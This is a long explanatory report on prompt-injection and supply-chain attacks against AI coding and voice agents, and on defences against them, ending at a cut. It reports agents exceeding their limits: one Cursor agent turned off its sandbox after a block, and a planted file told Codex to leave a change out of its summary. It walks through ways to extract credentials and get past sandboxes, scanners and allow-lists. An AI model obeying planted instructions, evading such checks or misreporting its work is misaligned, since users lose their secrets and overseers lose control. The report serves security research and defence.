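Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs, according to its makers. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a job that ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on every new GitHub issue. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could use this job to take over Cline's releases. He published the details in *Clinejection* under the name adnanthekhan.

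The job's settings let any GitHub user start the agent and let the agent run any command. The prompt also included the issue's title. As Willison (2026) explains, an attacker could therefore run a command on the pipeline's machine by writing a suitable title. The full attack went as follows:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message and tells the agent to install a helper program.
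2. The agent installs it. The installer runs a script of the attacker's, which the model has no chance to inspect.
3. The script replaces some of the project's saved libraries with tampered copies.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads those libraries. The attacker's code now runs inside that job and copies its publishing tokens.
5. The attacker uses the tokens to publish a version of Cline.

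Step 3 works because the jobs share a cache. Downloading a program's libraries for every run is slow, so jobs save them in the cache and reuse them. The issue-sorting job didn't need the cache, but any job of its kind can write to it. Nobody can overwrite an existing entry, but since November 2025 GitHub has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine libraries, then save tampered ones under the same names.

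Cline had limited the issue-sorting job's GitHub token, and the only secret directly exposed in that job was the Anthropic key. But anyone who stole the nightly job's tokens could publish to all of Cline's users, even though those tokens were for test versions. Two of the three registries Cline uses issue tokens for a publisher rather than for one product. The third, npm, issues them for a package, and Cline used the same package for test and final versions.

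Khan tried the first steps on his own copy of the repository, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model. The agent ran his code in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made.

### What happened to Cline's users

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Over the next five weeks he also tried email and a direct message to Cline's chief executive, but received only an automatic ticket number. He disclosed the flaw publicly on 9 February. That day, Cline removed the job, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and began replacing its tokens.

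On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold Cline tokens that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the still-active npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The tool itself was identical to the previous version, but a line added to the package also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent the user had not asked for. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), every developer who updated the tool in the meantime also got OpenClaw.

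grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gives the number in its title. grith was preparing to launch a security product for coding agents, and the messages from Cline that Khan quotes contain no count. The five million installs are a measure of what could have happened, since the intruder did not touch the editor extension that most of that figure describes. The damage was mild for a break-in of this kind, but the same added line could have installed a program that steals passwords.

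Snyk says that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had described, but Khan only presumes so. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly job failed several times in a way typical of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published. He could not confirm that the intruder had got in through an issue title, though that was the most obvious way. If the person behind those failures also published version 2.3.0, they had found the flaw before Khan's post appeared.

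### Comment and Control

Khan's attack needed a second job with more valuable secrets. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that an agent's own job often holds secrets worth stealing. His account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), covers three agents, two of which he tested with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the servers attackers usually use to direct machines they have broken into. Guan needed no such server because the instructions and the stolen keys both travelled through GitHub.

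| Agent | Where the instructions were | What the agent leaked | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic key and GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, presented as a security finding |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments under it | Gemini key | A public comment on the issue |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | A file in a new pull request |

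By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by an outsider's pull request, so the attack on Claude works only if the project has lifted that restriction. Some projects lift it because an agent that needs a key cannot otherwise review outsiders' code.

Copilot was the hardest target. Its agent starts only when someone assigns it an issue, so Guan put his instructions in an HTML comment, a note in the text that GitHub does not display. A maintainer would see a harmless request and assign it. GitHub had also built three protections into the harness, and Guan got past each of them:

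- The harness removed secrets from the process in which the agent runs commands. Other processes on the same machine still had them, and the agent could read them there.
- A scanner checked each change for text that looks like a token. The agent had encoded the stolen text, so the scanner did not recognise it.
- A firewall allowed connections only to approved addresses. GitHub has to be one of them, and the agent sent the file there as an ordinary code change.

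Anthropic rated the severity of the flaw in its product 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and blocked the command he had used to list running processes, but Guan points out that another common command can read the same information. Google accepted the report on Gemini and paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had meant to prevent such a theft. GitHub then paid $500 and called the weakness an architectural limitation that it was working to reduce.

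### Three rounds against Claude Code

According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), Elad Meged of the security company Novee attacked the agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. He attacked them with the default settings, so no vendor could blame a customer's configuration. He presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Novee builds agents that test other companies' security, so the findings also advertise its work.

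Arent's notes on the talk describe three successive attacks on Claude Code's GitHub Action, the package that runs Claude Code in a pipeline. Anthropic fixed each one, and Meged then found another.

At first, the harness let the agent run certain Git commands without approval if they passed 23 checks for disguised instructions. Meged found that one of these commands had an option that names a program for Git to run. His command contained none of the suspicious symbols the checks looked for, so the harness allowed it and Git ran his program. Anyone who could open an issue could use this method to obtain all the job's secrets.

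Anthropic removed most of the agent's commands, but Claude Code also had a list of more than 40 commands that it considered read-only and ran without asking. Commands on a second, shorter list could read only the project's folder. One command that prints files was on the first list but not the second, so the agent could use it to read any file on the machine, including the one that holds the job's secrets. A reporting feature then published the secrets in the job's summary. Anthropic initially replied that reading files was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to prevent. It closed the reporting route after Meged demonstrated the theft.

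Meged could now read the secrets but had no way to get them out. Claude Code asks for approval before it fetches an unfamiliar web address, but about 98 sites were exempt so that agents could look up documentation. One of these sites was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model and each model's page has a public download counter. Meged created 64 model repositories, one for each character that a secret might contain. The agent fetched a file from the repository for the secret's first character, which raised that repository's counter by one. Meged checked which counter had risen, and the agent then repeated the process for the next character.

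This last flaw, CVE-2026-54316, affected Claude Code from version 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, according to the official description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). The description adds that the exemption applied even when a project had restricted the agent's tools. INCIBE lists the flaw as medium severity. That is reasonable for the flaw alone, because an attacker also needs an injection and something worth reading, but Meged already had both in his attack.

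### Gemini CLI and the instructions left for the next Codex run

Google used Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, to sort new issues in the agent's own repository, with every tool call approved automatically. As in Copilot, the harness removed the secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands but left them in the parent process, where the agent could read them. A list of permitted commands should have prevented this, but the harness checked the list only when it set up the tools and did not check the commands the agent ran.

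An attacker with no privileges could open an issue and gain permission to change Gemini CLI's code, which many other projects install. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10. Google then changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no person is present, even though this broke existing set-ups.

OpenAI's pipeline for finding duplicate issues looked more carefully designed. It ran OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, twice. The first run, which was supposed to have no tools, read the stranger's issue and classified it. Ordinary software then checked the classification before a second run, which held a GitHub token, applied the label.

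Both runs worked in the same folder, however, and the first could still leave a file there. Codex reads a file called AGENTS.md at the start of each run and treats its contents as instructions. Meged's issue led the first run to write an AGENTS.md file. The classification was fine, so the check passed, and the second run, which had access to the token, followed the attacker's instructions. OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to its protected files. Underhill notes that other organisations may still have workflows in which two runs share a folder.

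### Faults in the model, the harness and the copied settings

All these attacks require the model to follow instructions written by a stranger, and models still often do. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026), a July 2026 benchmark from Concordia University, reports an attack success rate of 79%. Its 696 malicious issues are variants of only six originals from two projects, so the exact figure may not hold for other projects. Better training would lower the rate, but an attacker can keep trying with new issues.

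Most of the flaws Meged found were in the harness, where the code allowed more than labels such as "read-only" or "approved site" suggested. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) accordingly classifies the Hugging Face flaw as an overly permissive list of allowed inputs. A vendor can fix such a flaw for everyone who installs the update.

Other researchers found more vulnerabilities in the same Anthropic product. It normally lets only people with permission to change a repository start the agent. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that one of its two modes did not check whether the account behind a request belonged to a person, so an attacker could get past the restriction by registering a bot. Anthropic patched this within four days, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported another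 way that text in an issue could make the product expose a pipeline's secrets. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* says that users need to update both Claude Code and the separate GitHub package to fix the two vulnerabilities, and that neither vulnerability received a CVE number.

Cline's trigger was open because of a fault in its settings. The maintainers had turned off the harness's restriction with a line that admits every GitHub user. They may have copied that line, since RyotaK found it in example workflows that came with Anthropic's product, and developers tend to copy such examples into their own projects. These copies are the hardest part to fix, because updating the harness doesn't change settings files in other people's repositories. Cyber Security News' *Researchers Hack Google’s Gemini CLI Through Prompt Injections in GitHub Actions* also warns against the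 equivalent setting in Codex.

### Permissions that limit the damage

The simplest defence is to let only trusted people start the agent. This would have closed the route Khan found at Cline, but it makes the agent much less useful, since the maintainers wanted help with messages from strangers. It also fails if a trusted person starts the agent on a stranger's text, as happened with Copilot's hidden comment. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47751* describes another example, in which a maintainer asks Claude to review a pull request that contains a settings file, and the harness runs the attacker's program listed in it. Anthropic fixed this by taking the settings from the project's trusted branch. A sound rule therefore has to cover both who started the job and who wrote each thing the agent reads.

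If the agent must read strangers' issues, the project can put the reading and the publishing in separate jobs. The reading job gets no publishing token and no tool for running commands. It outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "bug" or "question", and ordinary software checks that the label is on the list before another job applies it. An injection could then do little more than produce a wrong label.

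Cline and OpenAI had both separated their jobs or runs, but those at Cline shared a cache and those at OpenAI shared a folder, which undid the separation. Khan therefore advises against loading a cache in any job that has publishing tokens, even though builds will take a few minutes longer. He also recommends publishing test versions under a different name and publisher, so that an attacker who steals a token from the nightly job cannot use it to reach ordinary users.

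Credentials should also expire quickly and permit very little. Eight days after Cline thought it had deleted its npm token, the token still worked. If it had expired after an hour, the copy used on 17 February would not have worked. But a short lifetime does not protect against code that uses the token immediately. In RyotaK's attack, the agent leaked an OIDC token, a short-lived proof of the job's identity, which the attacker could exchange for permission to change the repository. A credential's permissions therefore matter as much as its lifetime, and a job that only labels issues should not be able to obtain a token that can change code.

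Guan recommends the same approach for tools and network access, allowing the agent a short list and forbidding everything else. He argues that blocking individual commands is hopeless because there are too many ways to read the same file. Meged's download counters show that even a short list needs care, since a site that seems useful only for reading may let outsiders see what the agent has read.

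The model's API key is hard to remove from the reading job because the agent cannot run without it. Google and GitHub tried to hide credentials in another process on the same machine, but the agent found them. It would be safer to keep the key on a separate machine that forwards the agent's requests to the model. An attacker could still run up charges while the job ran, but could not steal the key.

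## Poisoned instruction files, plugins and extensions for coding agents

Coding agents follow their users' requests and also instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which are text files that hold standing instructions for a project. Plugins give the agent new abilities, and extensions build it into a code editor. Developers often get these files, plugins and extensions from other people, so an attacker who tampers with one can use it to attack the agent or the computer it runs on.

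### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security, which monitors coding agents on its customers' computers, reported that it had stopped one of these agents from installing malware. The agent was working in a customer's Downloads folder, where an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to install it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* identifies the malware as function-color, a package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The package was part of a campaign that went unnoticed for about two years.

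The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, never found out how the file got there. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, they assume that a browser downloaded it from a website that attackers had probably compromised. They showed that this is possible in a test described in Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), in which the browser saved the file to the Downloads folder as a visitor left a web page. By default, Chrome, Edge and Firefox save downloads there without asking where to put each file, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*.

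Windows and macOS prompt the user for approval before running a program downloaded from the internet. They show no prompt for an AGENTS.md file because it is plain text, which the computer can't run. But an agent can follow the instructions in the file, and the operating system treats the resulting commands as coming from the agent, which the user has already approved.

Developers want Codex to follow AGENTS.md, which normally explains how to format code or run tests. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that agents trust such files by design. Codex follows them only in trusted folders, but Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there. Codex then also trusts anything a website later adds to that folder.

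The planted file was 13 KB (roughly 2,000 words) and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Weizman and Samet say this helped the attack, because the agent refuses a short request to install the package.

### Two different attacks on Codex and Claude Code

In the tests, the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it a task, which could be anything. Before starting, Codex installed the package and added a server called "project tools" to its own settings, much as the Copilot and Kiro agents had changed theirs. These settings apply to every project on the computer, so every later Codex session would also run the attacker's command. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opens the calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine.

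Claude Code was harder to manipulate, so the researchers wrote a different attack for it. In a CLAUDE.md file, they asked the agent to save a small settings change, which they presented as setting up a company's internal gateway. The change sends Claude Code's requests to the attacker's server instead of Anthropic's. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but it made this change in about 50% of tests.

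Each request contains the user's login token, which keeps the user signed in. The researchers sent a captured token to Anthropic's service and gained access to the account without running any code on the victim's computer.

The attacker's server can also reply in place of the model. The next time Claude Code starts in that folder, the server can send it tool calls that run commands with the sandbox turned off. The attacker no longer needs to manipulate the model, because the harness takes its tool calls directly from the attacker. In about a fifth of tests, this happened within the same session because the file had caused Claude Code to start a helper agent, which immediately connected through the attacker's server.

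Anthropic had already fixed a flaw with a similar result. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that the security company Check Point had found a way to route a developer's Claude Code session through an attacker's server and capture login details. Forever's attack achieves a similar result by persuading the agent to change the setting itself.

The attacks had different wording and goals, so the 90% and 50% figures don't show that one product is safer. The figures are also hard to interpret because neither Help Net Security nor Clubic gives the number of attempts. Mynavi News says Claude Code ran remote code in 50% of tests, but Help Net Security applies the 50% figure to the settings change.

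The agent's permissions matter too. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* says that, by default, Codex in a Git project can write only inside the project, cannot change the project's own Codex settings, and has no network access. If similar limits applied in Downloads, Codex would need extra permission to change the settings for the whole computer and to download a package. The press accounts do not say which permissions the researchers had granted. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* says that success depends on the configuration and permissions, so the 90% figure does not apply to every Codex user who opens an affected folder.

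### Whether the vendors have anything to fix

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page. The press accounts include no reply from either company.

OpenAI did respond to a related report from NVIDIA, whose researchers built a malicious code library that created an AGENTS.md file while Codex was setting up a project. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary for the developer. OpenAI concluded that this did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised library. This reasoning is fair for a library, which can already run its own code. It fits the Downloads attack less well, because a website that saves a text file can't run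 anything on the computer until an agent follows the file's instructions.

The claim that there is nothing to patch also seems too strong. Windows and macOS can mark files that a browser has downloaded. A harness could check for that mark and ask the user before loading a marked instruction file, or refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted folder. Neither change would protect a developer who clones a project with Git, which doesn't normally add the mark.

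Asking the user to trust a folder is weak protection by itself. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), which covers separate research by Forever, Weizman says an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic and Microsoft had cited the trust prompt when they declined his reports about the browsers built into their coding tools. In one test from the research, Cursor's sandbox blocked a malicious command, and the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. Cursor has since patched the flaw used in the test.

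Forever says about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on their computers. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could itself visit the page that plants the file. These figures come from a company that sells protection for agents, and its customers may not be typical users.

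Forever advises users never to start an agent in the Downloads folder and to read any unfamiliar instruction file before an agent does. The first rule is easy to follow, but the second works only if people notice a malicious step in a long, boring document, and the available evidence suggests they often miss it.

### Clean-looking repositories and harmful setup steps

A developer who downloads a project usually has to install libraries, create settings and run a few commands before it works. The project's README file lists the steps, and developers often leave them to an agent.

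In mid-2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code using a repository that looked clean. The attack worked only when the agent followed the setup steps, so someone checking the repository's files for malware could miss it. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) lists dangers including stolen credentials and reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's computer that let the attacker type commands on it.

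The ReadSecBench benchmark measured how often agents follow malicious setup instructions in project documentation. According to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026), the researchers took 500 README files from open-source projects and added a malicious instruction that looked like normal setup, such as synchronising files with a server. Agents followed direct commands about 84% of the time and suggestions less often. When the instruction was in a document two links away from the README, they followed it about 91% of the time.

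The researchers also asked 15 people to read three documents each and flag anything unusual. None identified the malicious instructions. In 40% of the reviews, they commented on grammar or wording instead. The group was small, but the result casts doubt on Forever's advice to read instruction files first.

Automated scanners also struggle to tell malicious files from harmless ones. Rules that looked for commands and file paths often flagged harmless README files, which are full of both. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file, in a project called "coding-challenge", that caused an attacker's code to download and run when a developer opened the project. Security engines on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners, did not detect the file until several days after it was first submitted.

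Attackers can sometimes exploit instructions that a company has already published, without planting their own. Many software companies publish a file called llms.txt with instructions for agents on how to install their products. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the security company Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 outdated or mistaken references, many to packages and web addresses that anyone could register. Pandex published its own code under such names, and an agent ran it within four minutes.

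Pandex then asked different models to build a program using a company's documentation. Two OpenAI models ran Pandex's code at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at a medium setting ran it 30% of the time. The documentation was genuine and a person following it could have made the same mistake, so training models to recognise planted instructions would not help much here. The harness could instead require approval for any package not on a list the company has checked.

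*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over an active session with an AI coding assistant, which then recommended a malicious package. The package stole login tokens, and the attacker used a worm that spread across roughly 100 of the victim's repositories.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

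A plugin can combine written instructions with scripts and connections to outside tools. Red Hat (2026) points out that none of these parts runs in a sandbox and all have the user's full permissions. The user approves the installation but not each action the plugin later takes.

A harmless plugin can also become malicious if its author changes it or an attacker takes over its repository. Marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning each plugin to a reviewed version. Git identifies every saved version by a hash, a string of 40 characters calculated from the contents, so changed code has a different hash. The marketplace records the hash of the reviewed version, and the agent should install only code that matches it.

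AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes how this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned version from Git but never checked that they had received it. Git allows a branch, which is a separate line of changes, to have a name that looks like a hash. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could use such a name to make Git deliver different code. Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result.

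The attack did not require the model to obey planted text. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so malicious code could replace an installed plugin without the user clicking on anything. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), this would happen when the marketplace next pinned the plugin to a new version.

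The fix is to compare the hash of the delivered code with the pinned hash, and the agent has to do this because it downloads the code. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* gives the vendors' responses at the time of AIR's disclosure.

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix; GitHub said its own site does not allow branch names that imitate hashes |
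| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google had retired the product and directed users to its replacement, Antigravity |

GitHub's answer covers plugins stored on GitHub, but AIR objects that Copilot can also install them from other sites.

AIR, which sells a plugin marketplace that it says was not affected, calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. An intruder had published an altered Cline package seven months earlier, so that claim is hard to accept unless it covers only flaws in how agents install plugins. AIR also cites its earlier research, in which a malicious skill it built spread to more than 26,000 agents. That number indicates how far an add-on can spread, but not how many agents were attacked through Plugin4Shell.

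### The backdoored Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's extension marketplace. According to Cursor's security notice, as reported in Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 of the tampered extension were available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. Some press reports misreported this upper limit as the number of infected computers.

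The attacker had added code to the beginning of an otherwise normal extension. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the computer through SSH, a common system for remote access. It then opened a connection to the attacker's server that the attacker could use to connect back to the computer.

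The extension also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys. The names would help the attacker choose which computers to enter first.

Mistakes in the code limited the damage. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* cites an explanation from Phorion, the security company that discovered the malware. On a Mac, the code lacked the administrator rights to check whether remote login was off, so it received an error and skipped the step that would have turned remote login on. On Windows, it tried to use a Unix program that a standard installation does not have. Phorion warns that the backdoor would still work on a Mac where remote login was already on. Uninstalling the extension does not remove the backdoor.

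This was ordinary malware, and the same code would have worked in an extension that changes the editor's colours. The attacker did not need to deceive a model, so even a model that refused every prompt injection would not have stopped it. Claude Code would not have shown an approval prompt either, because the agent was not running the code.

*В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) reports that the Claude Code extension for Cursor, which contained a remote-access trojan, appeared under Anthropic's verified account. Checking the publisher's name would therefore not have exposed the trojan. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* adds that Cursor did not explain how the intruder got in, while Anthropic said that its own systems and its employees' laptops were not compromised.

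Reports differ on which marketplaces carried the extension. Phorion said it had found version 2.1.313 on Open VSX, an independent marketplace used by several editors. Cursor named only its own marketplace in its notice. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, another security company, disputes that the Open VSX copy was compromised, and Microsoft found no malicious copy on its own marketplace or on npm. The evidence clearly establishes only that Cursor's marketplace carried it. Phorion may have named Open VSX because editors like Cursor, which are not allowed to use Microsoft's marketplace, rely on it for extensions.

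### Tool poisoning and Ox Security's survey

Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection through a tool's description. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a name and description for each tool. The harness puts these into the model's context, so an attacker can give the model instructions by adding them to a description. For example, an attacker could use a currency converter's description to tell the agent to read a private file and include the contents in its request. The model might follow such an instruction even while using a different tool. The converter's code could be harmless, so checking only the code would miss the attack.

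Ox Security, which sells software security products, looked for this and other problems in 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They included npm packages, Python packages, MCP servers and skills. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Infosecurity Magazine reports these results:

| Share of flagged components with | MCP servers | Agent skills |
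|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

These are percentages of the components Ox had already flagged as suspicious, so they do not mean that a fifth of all MCP servers are poisoned. Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number of flagged components, so the overall rate cannot be worked out from its article and could be very low. Trent cites a different analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, or about 0.16%. He also cites a Snyk study that found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of skills, but that category includes mistakes such as exposed passwords.

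Skills can still be dangerous despite the zero reported for them. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains that MCP servers provide functions written in code, while skills load text into the model's context. Text does not run when someone installs it, but it can contain instructions for an agent to download and run a program. Trent describes the ClawHavoc campaign, in which malicious skills used such instructions to steal passwords and keys. In Ox's survey, 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions to send data out.

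Pinning would not solve most of these problems, even without a flaw like Plugin4Shell. It protects users when a safe component later becomes malicious, but 82% of the cases in Ox's survey were malicious in the first version Ox observed. Ox also found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on computers controlled by their publishers. Users of these servers have no copy of the code to inspect or pin, and the publisher can change it at any time.

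## Simulated callers against bank, IT and logistics voice agents

Companies now use AI agents to answer calls about lost cards, forgotten passwords and late deliveries. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Yuma, a vendor whose agents identify a caller, look up an order and then change the address, cancel the order or issue a refund. The survey presents this as Yuma's own account and includes no independent test of whether the agents act only for people entitled to ask. An attacker can reach a telephone agent just by calling, whereas reaching a browser or coding agent requires planting text where the agent will read it.

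### Two ways to build a voice agent

Many voice agents are cascades of three models. The first turns the caller's speech into text, the second is a language model that decides what to say and which tools to call, and the third reads the reply aloud. Other agents use a single audio language model that takes in sound and produces speech directly. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) note in *VAmoS Bench* that the parts of a cascade are often easier to control or replace, while a single model can respond faster and use information that a transcript leaves out. Some products mix the two designs.

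A cascade transcribes the caller's speech before the language model acts, so a developer can log the transcript or check it for suspicious requests. But the language model has to rely on that transcript. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers trained speech recognition models to add a bank transfer instruction whenever a particular person spoke. The language model received the instruction as part of the caller's words, and all four agents tested made harmful transfers. The attacker has to tamper with the speech model first, so the risk is mainly to companies that get that model from an untrustworthy source.

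A transcript also leaves out how a call sounds. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) cites US guidance on elder fraud that treats a second voice coaching the caller as a warning sign. A cascade that passes on only the caller's words would miss that voice. An audio language model could in principle respond to it, but because the model processes sound directly, an attacker can also hide instructions in the audio.

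### A caller the agent has not identified

At the start of a call, the caller could be a customer or a thief. Under the principle David C recommends, the agent should have only a stranger's privileges until the caller passes an identity check. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) point out in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* that even then, knowing who is speaking does not establish that the person is allowed to give a command or hear a private answer. For example, a customer's husband may give his real name but have no right to her bank balance.

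Approval prompts are also less useful on the telephone. A browser agent can protect its user by asking before it sends an email, but when a bank's voice agent asks a caller to confirm a transfer, the caller may be a thief impersonating the account holder. The bank has to get confirmation from the account holder another way, such as through its app.

The agent also has to reply quickly. Nine of the eleven systems that Meyer and colleagues tested had a median response time between 1.2 and 2.4 seconds. Like the critic in Chrome, a second model could review each action, but it would lengthen a pause that the caller can already hear.

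Genuine customers often fail identity checks because the agent mishears them. In *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, misheard details such as a digit of a postcode or the spelling of a name appeared in 32% of spoken runs, compared with 2% of text runs. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested twelve voice systems with simulated callers and found that 6% to 27% of conversations that reached a proper end failed authentication, depending on the system.

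Developers therefore give callers another chance. *τ-Voice* (2026) instructs its retail agent to always ask customers to spell their details letter by letter if authentication fails. This helps a customer on a bad line, but it also gives an impostor another guess. *SpeechGym* reports that its agent gave in to insistent, emotional callers whose tone a transcript would not have fully conveyed, but it doesn't report how often this happened.

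### Five attack goals and five personas

Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, simulated callers who were trying to misuse a voice agent. The researchers, from Fordham University and IBM Research, built agents for a bank's call centre, a company's IT help desk and a freight dispatcher. Each agent had a database of records and a set of tools. The attacks had five goals:

- Authentication bypass: get the agent to disclose protected information or take a protected action without a valid identity check.
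- Privacy leakage: get it to reveal personal details or sensitive internal information.
- Privilege escalation: get more authority than the caller should have, such as a credit limit above what the bank allows.
- Data poisoning: plant false information that the agent accepts and later relies on, such as an altered delivery instruction.
- Resource abuse: waste the agent's time. The scoring counted unrelated help, such as telling a joke or explaining photosynthesis.

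OpenAI's GPT-4o played the attacker, using synthetic speech. It took on five personas: an impatient customer, a friendly manipulator, a technical expert, a confused elderly person and someone pretending to work for the company. It made ten attempts at each goal with each persona, for a total of 50 attempts per goal and 250 per model. An attempt could last up to ten turns, each with one remark from the attacker and one reply, and the attacker could change its approach during the call. After each call, the researchers had the audio transcribed, and GPT-4o judged from the transcript whether the attack had succeeded.

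The voice agents ran on seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, three versions of Google's Gemini, and the freely downloadable Qwen2 Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. All of them date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. The comparison between two ways of giving an agent access to records is more likely to still apply, because it concerns the software around the model.

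### What happened when the agent could not read the records

In the first condition, the agent could read customer records directly. In the second, it could only send queries through an intermediary layer and use the results, without seeing the records. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the seven models.

| Attack goal | Direct access to records | Query-only access |
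|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 9.2% to 18.0% | 0% |
| Privacy leakage | 13.6% to 27.8% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | 6.4% to 27.8% | 3.2% to 14.8% |
| Data poisoning | 3.6% to 18.8% | 7.2% to 15.2% |
| Resource abuse | 36.8% to 71.8% | 44.8% to 71.2% |

An agent that reads the whole record may have the correct security answer in its context while it questions the caller. It could reveal the answer, or a persuasive caller could talk it into accepting a wrong one. If software checks the caller's answer and returns only the result, the model cannot reveal the correct answer or overrule the check.

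Hiding the records reduced privilege escalation for all seven models but did not eliminate it, because the attacker had valid credentials in every test except authentication bypass. The attacker could pass the identity check as a real customer and then ask for something that customer should not get.

Data poisoning became more common in five of the seven models, and Li and colleagues do not explain why. The increases were 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points, or fewer than two extra successes in 50 attempts, so they may be due to chance.

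The high rates for resource abuse are less serious than they sound. Meyer and colleagues estimate that a call costs between 2 and 21 cents, excluding telephone charges, so a caller would need to make a great many unrelated requests to do a bank serious harm. The agent instructions published by Li and colleagues also contain no rule against unrelated questions and forbid the agents from ever refusing to help.

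### Checks on a bank transfer

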